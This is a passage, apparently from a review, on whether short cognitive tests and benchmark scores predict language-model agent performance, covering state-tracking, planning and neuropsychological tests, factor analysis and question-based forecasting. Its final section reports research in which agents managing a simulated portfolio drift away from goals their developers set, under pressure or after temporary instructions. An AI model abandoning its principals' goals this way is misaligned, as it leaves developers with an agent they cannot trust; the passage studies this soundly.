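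This gap can harm the forecast because models seem to lose different amounts between the test and the job. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording instructions hurt some models' performance much more than others'. Suppose one model gets 95% of Stroop items right with the tuned prompt and 75% on average over five plain rewordings, while a second gets 90% and 88%. The first model scores higher on the published test, but the second is the better choice for a developer using untuned instructions.

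Testers can tell whether a model's mistakes are consistent or due to chance by giving each test item in several wordings and collecting several answers, which takes only a few more minutes. Agent runs are more expensive to repeat, so the success rates that researchers use to check a short test will often come from only a few runs.

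## State-tracking scores compared with agent scores across models

To find out whether a short test predicts agent results, researchers have to give the same models both the test and agent tasks. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for state tracking in *WMIP*, the November revision of a study they published in March as *Beyond Completion*. The two versions use different models and different measures of agent performance.

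### Twenty open models and ten agent tasks

In the March version, each question describes three, five or seven changes to an amount of points, stock or money, and the model has to give the result without writing out the steps. Twenty openly downloadable models, with between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters, answered 180 questions each and then attempted ten agent tasks, which a program scored.

The test scores and agent scores had a Kendall's τ of 0.612. If there were no ties, the two rankings agreed on about 153 of the 190 pairs of models. The confidence interval runs from 0.360 to 0.814, so the true share of agreeing pairs could be anywhere from 68% to 91%. Hou and colleagues had planned this analysis in advance, and they compared the result with four other predictors of the agent scores:

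| Predictor | Models | τ with agent scores | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking (3 to 7 changes) | 20 | 0.612 | 81% |
| Number of parameters | 20 | 0.444 | 72% |
| 100 general questions | 20 | 0.428 | 71% |
| Questions with a single change | 15 | 0.411 | 71% |
| Questions whose changes cancel out | 15 | −0.031 | 48% |

The tracking test predicted agent scores better than model size or the general questions did, but the confidence intervals for both differences include zero. Ranking the models by size alone put nearly three in four pairs in the correct order.

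The group also calculated a partial τ, which measures how well two rankings agree after removing the influence of a third:

partial τ = (τ_xy − τ_xz × τ_yz) / √((1 − τ_xz²) × (1 − τ_yz²))

Here x is the tracking test, y the agent score and z the measure held constant. Hou and colleagues report 0.503 with model size held constant and 0.411 with the general questions held constant. The formula cannot give the second number, because with τ_xy = 0.612 and τ_yz = 0.428 the result is at least 0.48 whatever the value of τ_xz. They probably used a different method or fewer models, so 0.411 is only a rough indication that some association remains.

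### One attempt per task, and models of very different sizes

Each model attempted each of the ten tasks once. A model that could solve half of all tasks of this kind would solve between three and seven out of ten about 89% of the time, so two equally good models could differ by four tasks. This chance variation comes from which ten tasks the group chose. Repeating the same tasks would probably have changed little, because the models always chose the most likely next word. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish how consistent the agent scores are.

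The wide range of sizes makes agreement easier, because size alone separates many of the models. Adding Llama 3.1 70B as a further check raised τ slightly, to 0.627, which implies that the test ordered the new model correctly against about 18 of the other 20. But the new model was twice as large as any of the others, so its size alone would have suggested a place near the top.

Six of the 20 models belong to the Qwen family, and among these τ was 0.894. Models in one family differ mainly in size, and Hou and colleagues concede that this may inflate the overall result. But τ stayed between 0.503 and 0.649 when any one family was left out. Combining each family into one data point, for 13 points in total, gave a τ of 0.538. The association therefore does not depend on one company's models, although it could still depend on size.

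DeepSeek-R1 14B may have scored well on the tracking questions because it wrote down steps that the other models did not, even though the test was supposed to rule this out. It got 98% of the questions right. DeepSeek made it by retraining Qwen2.5 14B, which got 47%, to write out its reasoning before answering. When the group told 15 models to work step by step, all of them scored at least 93%. DeepSeek-R1 14B was also one of two models whose answers were so long that the scoring program had trouble reading them.

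Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 5% of the questions with seven changes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B answered all of them correctly. Both got between 90% and 95% of the general questions right. Hou and colleagues present this as evidence that ordinary tests hide differences in how models work. If the only difference is that DeepSeek-R1 writes down its steps, an agent built on Llama could close most of the gap by keeping notes.

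The group also asked the same questions both as bare text and in a chat format. The two resulting rankings of 15 models had a τ of 0.524, so about a quarter of the pairs changed order. These rankings agreed less with each other than the test scores did with the agent scores. This could be chance, since the comparison with agent scores covers 20 models rather than 15 and both values are uncertain, but it is a reason to doubt that the agreement with agent scores comes only from the ability the test is meant to measure.

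### What the control questions can show

The March argument for state tracking relied mainly on the questions whose changes cancel out. For example, Alice gains 3 points and immediately loses 3, so the correct answer is always her starting score. These questions look like the real ones and contain the same kind of arithmetic, but scores on them were unrelated to agent results. Hou and colleagues concluded that the test predicted agent results because it measured keeping track of a changing amount, not reading and adding numbers.

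When the changes in a question cancel out, a model can answer correctly by repeating the starting score, without doing any arithmetic. A weak model that does this does as well on the test as a strong model that works through every change, so these questions would fail to predict agent results even if arithmetic mattered a great deal.

Questions with a single change are a better control, because the model has to do a sum but doesn't have to carry the result any further. Their τ of 0.411 covers only 15 of the 20 models, so it can't be compared directly with the tracking test's 0.612. The group reports that the tracking test's τ was 0.491 higher than that of the cancelling questions, which was −0.031, so the tracking test's τ in that comparison must have been about 0.46. If the comparison used the same 15 models, as seems likely, the tracking test predicted agent results hardly better than the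 single-change questions did.

Questions with more changes predicted agent scores less well, although they should predict them better if the test measures something that long tasks require. Among 12 models, τ was 0.619 for three changes, 0.545 for five and 0.509 for seven. The longer questions were probably too hard to separate the models well, since average accuracy fell from 51% to 19%. With 20 changes, τ was −0.333 among only five models, a result that chance alone would often produce. In a similar test from another benchmark, with 200 changes, all 20 models scored zero.

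Hou and colleagues also compared models' scores on the cognitive tests with their scores on two sets of harder tasks. One set had five-step tasks in everyday language, and the other combined eight or nine changes with interfering material. In both, the models that scored better on the cognitive tests tended to do worse. The group says it compared too few models to draw a conclusion, but the same caution should apply to favourable results from small samples.

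### Eighteen models and a public leaderboard

In November, the group tested 18 other models and replaced its own ten tasks with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models use software tools. According to *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), the leaderboard covers calling functions one at a time or several at once, making no call when none is appropriate, and handling multi-step tasks in which earlier calls change the situation.

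This is a better criterion than ten tasks that one group designed and ran once, because the scores come from outside and cover far more cases. But it is less like the date-library job in one respect, because it mostly tests whether a model makes the right call now, while the job also requires the agent to remember at step 170 what it was told at the start. A high correlation with the leaderboard would be evidence that a test predicts tool use, but it would not show that the test predicts goal drift or errors that build up over hundreds of steps.

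The models got 84.9% of the single-step sums right, but only 31.7% of the questions that asked for one number after three to seven changes. If each change carried the same 15.1% risk of an error, accuracy would be 61% after three changes, 44% after five and 32% after seven, or about 46% on average with equal numbers of questions at each length. Differences between models can't explain the shortfall, because a mixture of strong and weak models would raise the expected average. Something other than errors in single sums must therefore go wrong when a model handles several changes at once. With 50 or more changes, no model got more than 10% right.

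These results support the view that state tracking is a separate difficulty, but they don't show that it predicts agent performance better than simpler abilities do. The tracking test had a τ of about 0.42 to 0.45 with the leaderboard, while single-step arithmetic had a τ of 0.69 to 0.74. Ignoring ties, the tracking test ordered 71% to 73% of model pairs the same way as the leaderboard, and single-step arithmetic ordered 85% to 87% the same way. The confidence intervals of the differences include zero, so arithmetic may not be the better predictor, but these results give developers no reason to prefer the tracking test.

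The March version had ruled out arithmetic mainly with the cancelling questions. The single-step questions now predict the criterion at least as well as the tracking questions, even though they require no tracking. The simplest explanation is that both kinds of question reflect general capability. The tracking questions may instead measure something relevant to agents but contain too much noise for it to show. The data cannot separate these explanations.

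In March, Hou and colleagues wrote that their framework would be undermined if tests like theirs never improved a forecast beyond what ordinary task results provide. The November findings do not establish that, since they come from one criterion and a small sample, but they remove the main support for the group's claim of added predictive value. In March, the group also recommended that evaluators use such tests alongside ordinary benchmarks, and it listed testing at least 30 models, including commercial ones, as a next step. The November version still reports the positive correlation with the leaderboard, but it presents the test mainly as a way to compare different numbers of changes, kinds of question and answer formats on identical items.

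### From 0 to 60 correct answers out of 60

The answer format affected scores more than almost anything else. When Hou and colleagues allowed longer answers, told the models to write out the steps and asked for the result on the last line, average accuracy rose from 31.7% to 88.0%. They attribute most of the rise to the new instructions and little to the longer answer limit.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 0 of 60 questions correctly under the short output limit and 60 of 60 under a longer one. Under the short limit, it probably began to explain its calculation and ran out of space before stating the result. By the rule of three, the first score indicates an accuracy below about 5% and the second an accuracy above about 95%. A developer who saw only the first score would rank the model below far less capable ones.

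One such case can distort a whole ranking. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, and each model appears in 17 of them. Suppose the best model on the leaderboard scores zero on the short test because of the output limit. All 17 of its pairs are then in the wrong order. If it moved to the top of the test ranking, τ would rise by

2 × 17 / 153 = 0.22

That is most of the gap between the tracking test and single-step arithmetic. Formatting problems could therefore have made the tracking test look like a worse predictor than it is. In March, response format could instead have made it look like a better one, if DeepSeek-R1 14B scored well because it wrote out its steps.

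The developer of the coding agent has to decide which format to trust. The format that allows written steps is closer to the agent's working conditions, because the agent can keep a checklist. But in March the models' scores differed little in that format, and their ranking correlated only weakly with their ranking on the bare questions (τ = 0.105).

### Three short tests and six models

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues asked whether short tests improve a forecast that already includes a benchmark score. They reused the runs from their main study, which examines what prewritten plans and final checks add to a harness. The data are 1,547 runs by six models on 16 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in seven harness configurations.

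The six models also took three short tests with nine items each, and repeated each item three times. In the planning test, a model writes a plan for a request such as cancelling an order, and a scorer checks whether the plan includes the necessary steps in the right order. The second test covers tool use, including whether the model chooses the right tool and supplies the right inputs. The third measures how well a model detects failures. Like the Stroop task, each test isolates one ability that an agent should need, though these three are not adapted from psychology.

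Only the planning test gave consistent results. Zhang and colleagues checked consistency by splitting the items into halves and comparing the scores. The planning test reached 0.968. The failure-detection test reached 0.761, but its plausible range ran from −0.739 to 0.931. The tool test came out at −2.116. A value this low looks impossible for a correlation, but the usual adjustment for the shorter length of half a test can produce it. If the halves correlate at about −0.51, the adjusted value is

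2 × (−0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = −2.1

The tool test failed because nearly all models scored close to the maximum, so the differences between them were small and random. Zhang and colleagues added harder items, but the six models still averaged between 92% and 100% on them, and consistency rose only to 0.349.

They fitted a statistical model to the runs of five language models, used it to forecast whether the sixth would succeed in each of its runs, and repeated this with each of the six left out in turn. The baseline forecast used a score from a 24-item benchmark and three features of the task, such as how many actions its reference solution contains. To this baseline they then added either scores from the three short tests or estimates of the same abilities taken from each model's runs on other tasks.

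| Information in the forecast | Variation explained (R²) | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and task features | 0.152 | 0.734 | 0.204 |
| The same, plus three short tests | 0.154 | 0.744 | 0.203 |
| The same, plus abilities estimated from agent runs | 0.083 | 0.715 | 0.220 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better. Adding the short tests improved all three measures very slightly. Surprisingly, the estimates from agent runs made the forecasts worse, even though they came from the same kind of work as the outcome. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither source reliably improved prediction across six models, but they did not calculate confidence intervals.

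Six models are too few to settle the question. Each forecast for a new model is based on only five others, and the statistical model has to estimate five unknowns from them, an intercept and a weight for each of four scores (the benchmark and the three short tests). It can usually match the average success of those five models exactly, even if the tests are irrelevant, so a good fit is no evidence that the forecast for the sixth will be right. The 1,547 runs don't solve this problem because they all come from the same six models.

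The published scores also show how much depends on one model. The last column gives the share of successful runs in the plainest harness.

| Model | Benchmark | Planning test | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 97.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.8% | 79.4% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95.8% | 71.1% | 60.4% |
| GLM-4 Air | 87.5% | 93.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen Turbo | 79.2% | 94.6% | 14.3% |
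| GLM-4 Flash | 70.8% | 94.0% | 8.3% |

The benchmark and the success rates rank nine pairs of models in the same order and five in opposite orders, with one tie, so τ is 0.27. This result depends heavily on Claude Haiku, which has only 11 recorded runs and completed none of them. Without it, no pair disagrees and τ is 0.9.

The planning test did worse, ranking the models almost in reverse even though it was the most consistent of the three tests. It agrees with the success rates on 2 of the 15 pairs and disagrees on 13 (τ = −0.73). Perhaps planning well in writing has little to do with handling customers, or perhaps the scorer did not recognise usable plans from the two DeepSeek models because of their format. A statistical model can still use the planning score by giving it a negative weight, but a developer who picked the model with the best score would have picked the one that never succeeded.

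Zhang and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tested whether failure-detection scores were related to how much a final check in the harness helped. A conventional calculation gave a p-value of 0.00007, which would normally be very strong evidence of a relationship, but the p-value rose to 0.54, which is no evidence, in a second calculation that left out one model at a time.

### Other correlations, and some that did not appear

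Hou and colleagues cite a study by Momentè and colleagues (2025) that found a rank correlation of 0.72 between nine models' scores on the 3-back memory task and their scores on dialogue games. In the 3-back task, the model reads a sequence of items and says whether each one matches the item three places earlier. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the explanation for it is speculative. Dialogue games are closer to agent work than a list of questions is, because the model has to use earlier turns, but they don't test long tasks that use tools.

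The March version also cites an analysis of τ-bench runs by Chaduvula and colleagues (2026), in which inconsistencies in state tracking were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in others. This isn't evidence that a short test of state tracking would predict failure, because the inconsistencies were measured during the agents' runs, and a run already failing for another reason may produce more of them.

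Hou and colleagues reported a much stronger correlation between agent scores and a test of whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They altered steps in the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. They compared seven models on this test and on ten multi-step scenarios with tools, where GPT-4o graded planning, state tracking, recovery from errors and adherence to the goal. Kendall's τ was 0.905, meaning that the test and the scenarios put 20 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order. Leaving out one model at a time gave values from 0.6 to 1. The group warns that GPT-4o's grades could be biased and that people should check them.

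They found no comparable result for interference. In their own test, models had to recall one list after reading a second, competing list. Every model got everything right, so there were no differences to compare with agent results.

Evidence on control is also weak. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a text version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires working out a sorting rule from feedback and noticing when it changes. Across ten models, scores on a hard version correlated at only 0.24 with scores on a task-switching benchmark, a result that was not statistically significant (p = 0.50). The paper's explanation is that the benchmark requires one switch per item, while the card test requires the model to find a new rule repeatedly. That is plausible, but with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5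 to 0.8.

Neither test involves an agent, but if two short tests that seem to measure the same flexibility rank models so differently, at most one of them can be a good guide to whether a coding agent returns to its original rule after an interruption. The study's average score over all its tests had a 0.86 correlation with general benchmarks across ten models, which makes it a good measure of general capability. But general capability does not always predict agent performance well. In *APTBench* (2025), most correlations between general and agent benchmarks were weak and negative.

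## Broad benchmark scores as a rival predictor

A developer choosing a model for the date-library job can look up published benchmark scores in a few minutes. A cognitive diagnostic is worth running only if it improves on a forecast based on those scores.

### Why almost any two tests agree

In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, a shared component that contributes to every score. Language models show the same pattern, partly because a larger model trained on better data scores higher on almost every test.

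Researchers estimate the general factor with factor analysis. They calculate the correlation between every pair of tests and look for the smallest number of hidden variables that could produce all these correlations. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with the hidden variable. If two tests have only the general factor in common, then

correlation = loading of test A × loading of test B

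*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* applied factor analysis to 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard academic questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Two of the benchmarks test agents. Terminal-Bench, in which agents type commands, had a loading of 0.834, and a version of τ-bench had 0.818. The general factor alone should therefore produce a correlation of 0.943 × 0.834, or 0.79, between GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench scores.

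The same arithmetic applies to a cognitive diagnostic. A short test with a loading of 0.75, lower than that of any of the ten benchmarks, and no special connection to agent work would still have a correlation of 0.63 with Terminal-Bench. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.43. The state-tracking test of Hou and colleagues had a τ of 0.42 to 0.45 with a tool-use leaderboard. Their models and criterion were different, so the close match is partly luck, but a τ of this size can arise without any specific link between state tracking and tool use.

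Holding one general benchmark constant removes only part of this effect. If the benchmark has a loading of 0.8, and the diagnostic and Terminal-Bench have the loadings above, the diagnostic and Terminal-Bench would still have a partial correlation of 0.38, or a partial τ of about 0.30. This is because one benchmark measures general capability imperfectly and the diagnostic is a second measurement of it. In March, Hou and colleagues reported 0.411 after holding 100 general questions constant, and much of that could have arisen in this way. The diagnostic would still improve the forecast, but so would any other general benchmark. An average of many benchmarks is a better control because it comes closer to the general factor.

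Terminal-Bench's loading of 0.834 means that the general factor accounts for 70% (0.834²) of the variation in its scores. The other 30% is partly noise and partly differences between models that the general factor misses, and a diagnostic could still predict those differences.

### Three tests from neuropsychology

The study also introduced NeuroCognition, a set of three adapted neuropsychological tests, and gave it to ten models. In Raven's matrices, the model sees a grid of nine cells with one missing and must work out what belongs there. In the spatial working memory test, it opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and loses points for reopening a box already shown to be empty. The third test is the card-sorting task with changing rules.

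Average scores on NeuroCognition and on eleven standard benchmarks have a correlation of 0.86, so they share about 74% of their variance. Averaging helps produce this overlap, because combining several tests tends to cancel out what is peculiar to each and leave the general factor. Adding more cognitive tests therefore makes the total score more consistent, but also more like the benchmark average that a developer already has.

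Some individual tests were less closely related to the general factor. The image version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. This second correlation is based on only six models, so its true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. The researchers suggest that both tests measure abstract visual reasoning, which standard benchmarks often miss.

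Another possible explanation, suggested by Grok 4 Fast's scores, is that the image version departs from the general factor mainly because it tests whether a model can read the picture, which matters little for the date-library job. With multiple-choice answers, Grok 4 Fast was the best of the ten models when the matrices were text (69%) and the worst when they were images (8.6%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight options).

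The spatial memory test is closer to what the coding agent needs, since the model has to remember which boxes it has opened, much as the agent has to remember which files it has converted. In the easy text version, nine of the ten models got a perfect score. A harder version, with twelve boxes and two kinds of token, separated them better, with scores from 0.54 to 1. These scores correlated at 0.43 with results on a question-answering task that presents its text one word per turn, but with ten models this could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The study did not compare the individual tests with agent runs, so it is unknown whether the variation in test scores that the general factor doesn't explain predicts anything about agents.

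### Forecasting from a hundred cheap questions

*PACE* searched existing benchmarks for the questions that best forecast agent scores, rather than picking tests that resemble agent failures. It used the results of 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, on about 44,000 questions from 19 non-agent benchmarks, along with the models' scores on four agent benchmarks. The agent benchmarks were GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with screenshots, and SWT-Bench, in which the agent writes tests that expose a bug. All four were run in the same harness, OpenHands.

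For each question, the researchers calculate how closely the models' results on it match their ranking on the agent benchmark. They select some questions by this number alone. They select others by multiplying it by a measure of how much the question contributes to the overall pattern of differences between models. They keep 100 questions in total. In outline, the forecast is then a weighted sum of a model's results x on these questions:

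forecast = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

A regression finds the weights w that best reproduce the known agent scores. To check the method, the researchers omit one model, choose questions and weights using the other 13, and predict the omitted model's score. They repeat this for each of the 14 models.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Spearman's rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
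|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

Like Kendall's τ, Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, but it is usually higher on the same data. Ordering 84% of pairs correctly corresponds to a τ of about 0.69, which is a good result for less than 1% of the cost of running the agents.

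The small average error does not mean that the predicted ranking is accurate. On SWE-bench Verified, another regression method, the lasso, had an average error of 2.82 points, not much worse than 2.09, although its ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the true one (Spearman's correlation of 0.15). The 14 models probably score so close together on this benchmark that even a poor forecast is only a few points off. A developer choosing between them needs the ranking, which was least accurate on this benchmark.

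### Thirteen models and 44,000 questions

Choosing 100 questions from such a large pool risks overfitting, which means finding patterns that exist only in these 13 models. Suppose exactly six of the 13 answer each question correctly, and chance alone determines which six. The probability that they are the six best agents is 1 in 1,716, and the probability that they are the six worst is the same. Both kinds of question count as informative, because the regression can give a question a negative weight. Among 44,238 such questions, about 52 would perfectly separate the strong agents from the weak ones by luck.

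The researchers take several precautions against overfitting. They repeat the whole selection each time they leave out a model, so the forecast for that model can't benefit from questions chosen to fit it. They judge each question separately instead of fitting all 44,000 at once. They also resample the agent tasks many times, so that the weights depend less on which tasks a benchmark happens to contain. The lasso, which selects questions and fits weights in one step, shows why these precautions are necessary. Its average error was 0.51 points on the models used to fit it and 5.69 points on models it had not seen, compared with 2.88 and 3.80 for the researchers' own method.

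Eleven of the 14 models have a close relative among the others, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 or Kimi K2 and K2.5. When the researchers leave out one of these models, its relative still helps to choose the questions, which makes the test easier than forecasting a model from a new developer. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and the rankings are sensitive to details of the method. Without resampling, for example, the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified drops from 0.67 to 0.39. The researchers also warn that the weights of individual questions may be unreliable.

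They also did not compare their forecast with a plain average of the 19 benchmarks, so it is unclear whether choosing questions predicts better than general capability alone. The results suggest it may add little, since 25 questions ranked the models about as well as 100 did (0.83 against 0.81).

The questions chosen as predictors often have little to do with the agent's work. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair code from text descriptions, but 63 of the 100 questions chosen for it came from benchmarks of visual puzzles and web page screenshots. The researchers explain that most of the models can already handle ordinary coding questions, so those questions don't distinguish between the models. A cognitive diagnostic such as an interference test could therefore closely resemble the problem with `parse_date` and still be a worse predictor than a picture puzzle.

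### Weak correlations among similar models

*APTBench* seems to contradict this optimistic view. Across about a dozen models, it found weak and mostly negative correlations between scores on agent benchmarks and scores on general benchmarks, such as the knowledge test MMLU and the school maths test GSM8K. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K but did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which both scored above 92 on GSM8K.

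One reason for the difference is that the general scores came from base models, while the agent scores came from the finished versions of the same models. A base model has learned to continue text but has not had the training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Companies differ in how much of that training they devote to agent work, and a base model's score can't reflect those differences. *PACE* tested the finished versions of its 14 models on the general questions.

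The narrow range of scores also matters. Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, whereas their scores on SWE-bench Verified ran from about 20 to over 60. This is range restriction, the problem that employers face when they see only the people they hired. Suppose that a general and an agent benchmark have a correlation of 0.75 across all models. Among a group whose general scores vary only 30% as much, the expected correlation is

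0.75 × 0.3 / √(1 − 0.75² + 0.75² × 0.3²) = 0.32

With a dozen models, a true correlation of 0.32 would come out negative about one time in six. Because every comparison used largely the same models, one unlucky sample could have made many of the correlations negative. The researchers also took scores from companies' own reports, so some scores were missing and the harnesses sometimes differed.

The choice of questions also made a difference. *APTBench* used the average score on each general benchmark, which counts easy questions as much as those that distinguish between models, whereas *PACE* kept only the questions that do. For its own test, *APTBench* turns successful agent trajectories into short questions, for example by showing a model the first steps of a repair and asking it to choose the next one. Base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the finished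 models' results on SWE-bench Verified.

This comparison somewhat favours the new questions, because their results cover fewer models than those for the general benchmarks. One missing model, Qwen3-235B, had the highest MMLU score but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower MMLU scores, so the general benchmarks might also have predicted better without it. Still, the result is evidence that short questions can capture differences in agent training that knowledge and maths tests miss. The correlation was even stronger when the researchers left out the questions with the longest texts, so long texts alone did not make the test a better predictor.

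### Two tests of the same benchmarks

The models in *APTBench* also came out within about a year of one another. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that much of the general factor tracks release date. The study uses a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and its main analysis covers the 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of these benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and two successors of τ-bench, represent paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Zhu calls them economic benchmarks and asks whether they measure anything that the others don't.

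Zhu tested whether the four economic benchmarks form a separate factor and found that they do not. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and a model's release date explained about half of the variation in this factor. When Zhu subtracted the effect of release date from every score and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, although the confidence interval for this drop includes zero. The economic benchmarks still did not form a separate factor.

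A predictive test instead hides one economic benchmark and forecasts its scores from the other eleven. Zhu compared several forecasts on configurations that had played no part in fitting them:

| Forecast from | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |
| Three factors, release date and model size | 80% |

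The three factors did better than the plain average, and the confidence interval for the improvement excludes zero. By this test, the benchmarks measure more than one thing, although the structural test found only one factor.

The two tests give different results because their thresholds differ. A second factor passes the structural test only if it accounts for more variation than the second factor usually does in random data of the same size. The threshold was 1.57, in units where each benchmark contributes 1, and the second factor reached 0.91. The predictive test requires only that the forecasts improve consistently, and a gain of four percentage points was enough. A cognitive diagnostic could therefore be useful even if factor analysis found nothing distinctive about it.

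The predictive advantage reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which made larger errors overall. The advantage also appeared when the hidden benchmark was one of the eight others, so it is not specific to agent work. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench, the forecast could still draw on the two successors of τ-bench. Forecasting agent results with a cognitive diagnostic is harder, because the forecast is meant to come before anyone has run the agent on anything similar.

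### What a diagnostic has to beat

In Zhu's table, the average of published benchmark scores already explains about 77% of the variation between models on this kind of work. A diagnostic has to explain part of the remaining 23%, some of which is noise that no test can forecast. It should also do better than an alternative that costs as little to run. In the November study by Hou and colleagues, single sums predicted tool use at least as well as state tracking did, and the 100 questions in *PACE* would be harder to beat. A fair comparison would test how well each one forecasts results for models that were not used to choose or fit it.

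The diagnostic is most likely to improve predictions among models of similar age and strength, where release dates and general scores differ little. But few such models exist at any time, and chance strongly affects their ranking.

All the benchmark forecasts above predict average scores, not consistency over repeated runs or success on longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability doesn't simply follow accuracy. A goal-maintenance test that adds nothing to the forecast of SWE-bench scores could therefore still be worth running if it identified which of two models with equal scores was more likely to edit `rates.py`.

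## Long sessions in which goals and rules are lost

To test whether a cognitive diagnostic identifies the model more likely to edit `rates.py`, we first need to measure how often each model breaks such a rule in a long run. Most agent benchmarks don't record this, because they check only whether the agent finished the task. Several research groups have therefore built long sessions in which something pushes the agent away from its goal or rules, and they measure how far it departs from them. None of these groups gave its models a battery like *CogBattery*, but one ran a shorter test alongside its long sessions, and others published results from both early and late in a session. We can use these results to check how much a quick measurement would have revealed.

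### Managing a fund under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 run an investment portfolio for a fictional company. The developer's instruction set one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio low. Some stocks suited this goal and others earned more, so the agent could not pursue both low emissions and high returns with the same money. In each step, which represented one quarter, it read the new prices and used its tools to buy or sell shares. It also received news articles and emails with arguments for the other goal, for example from a pension fund that needed higher returns, but none contained an instruction to change its goal.

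To score drift, the researchers compare each run with a calm run of the same model. If the agent spends 80% of its budget on suitable stocks in the calm run and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. This way, a model's ordinary mistakes in choosing stocks don't count as drift. Another score measures what the agent fails to do. In some runs, the developer tells the agent to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size, then return to low emissions. By then the agent owns mostly high-emission stocks, which it has to sell. The score is the share of the portfolio still in those stocks at the end, minus the share in the calm run.

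Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In 240 runs with a temporary goal, it never spent a smaller share on the right stocks than in its calm runs. By the rule of three, it would spend a smaller share in at most about 1.3% of such runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, spent its new money correctly but kept more of the old stocks the longer the temporary phase had lasted. A coding agent makes the same kind of mistake when it adds temporary workarounds as instructed but never removes them.

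A single goal-maintenance score could not have predicted all these results, because the models ranked differently in different settings. When the goal was profit and the instruction simply stated it, the stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had drift scores above 0.9 under pressure, close to the maximum. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers also combined pressure with a temporary goal and asked each agent at the end what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, GPT-4o did so less often than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and GPT-4o mini did so in most runs. Both stronger models therefore did better than both weaker ones in this setting, the reverse of the profit result.

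These settings also differed in the agent's goal and in how firmly the developer worded it. When the developer called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions, every model drifted less, and drift nearly disappeared when the agent faced only pressure. The developer's wording can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

To find out what causes drift, Arike and colleagues first replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most models drifted much less, so length alone does not explain the drift. The researchers then restored the original messages but replaced all the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. The more random strings the record contained, the more the models drifted, which suggests that models continue whatever pattern appears in their own earlier behaviour. Sinha and colleagues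 saw the same tendency in the running-total task.

The nonsense experiment resembles a cognitive diagnostic because it uses meaningless material to measure one weakness. Models that did badly in it also tended to drift more in the ordinary trading runs. But the researchers tested only four models, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence suggestive. They also advise against using their simulation to compare newer models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scores near zero, which leaves no room for a better model to improve on it.

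### A history that a weaker agent wrote

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran seven newer models in the same simulation. They scored the state of the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget

If the agent has invested everything, drift is the share held in unsuitable stocks. With 70% in suitable and 30% in unsuitable stocks, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3. Drift measured this way returns to zero if the agent corrects itself, whereas the score of Arike and colleagues adds up purchases over the whole evaluation.

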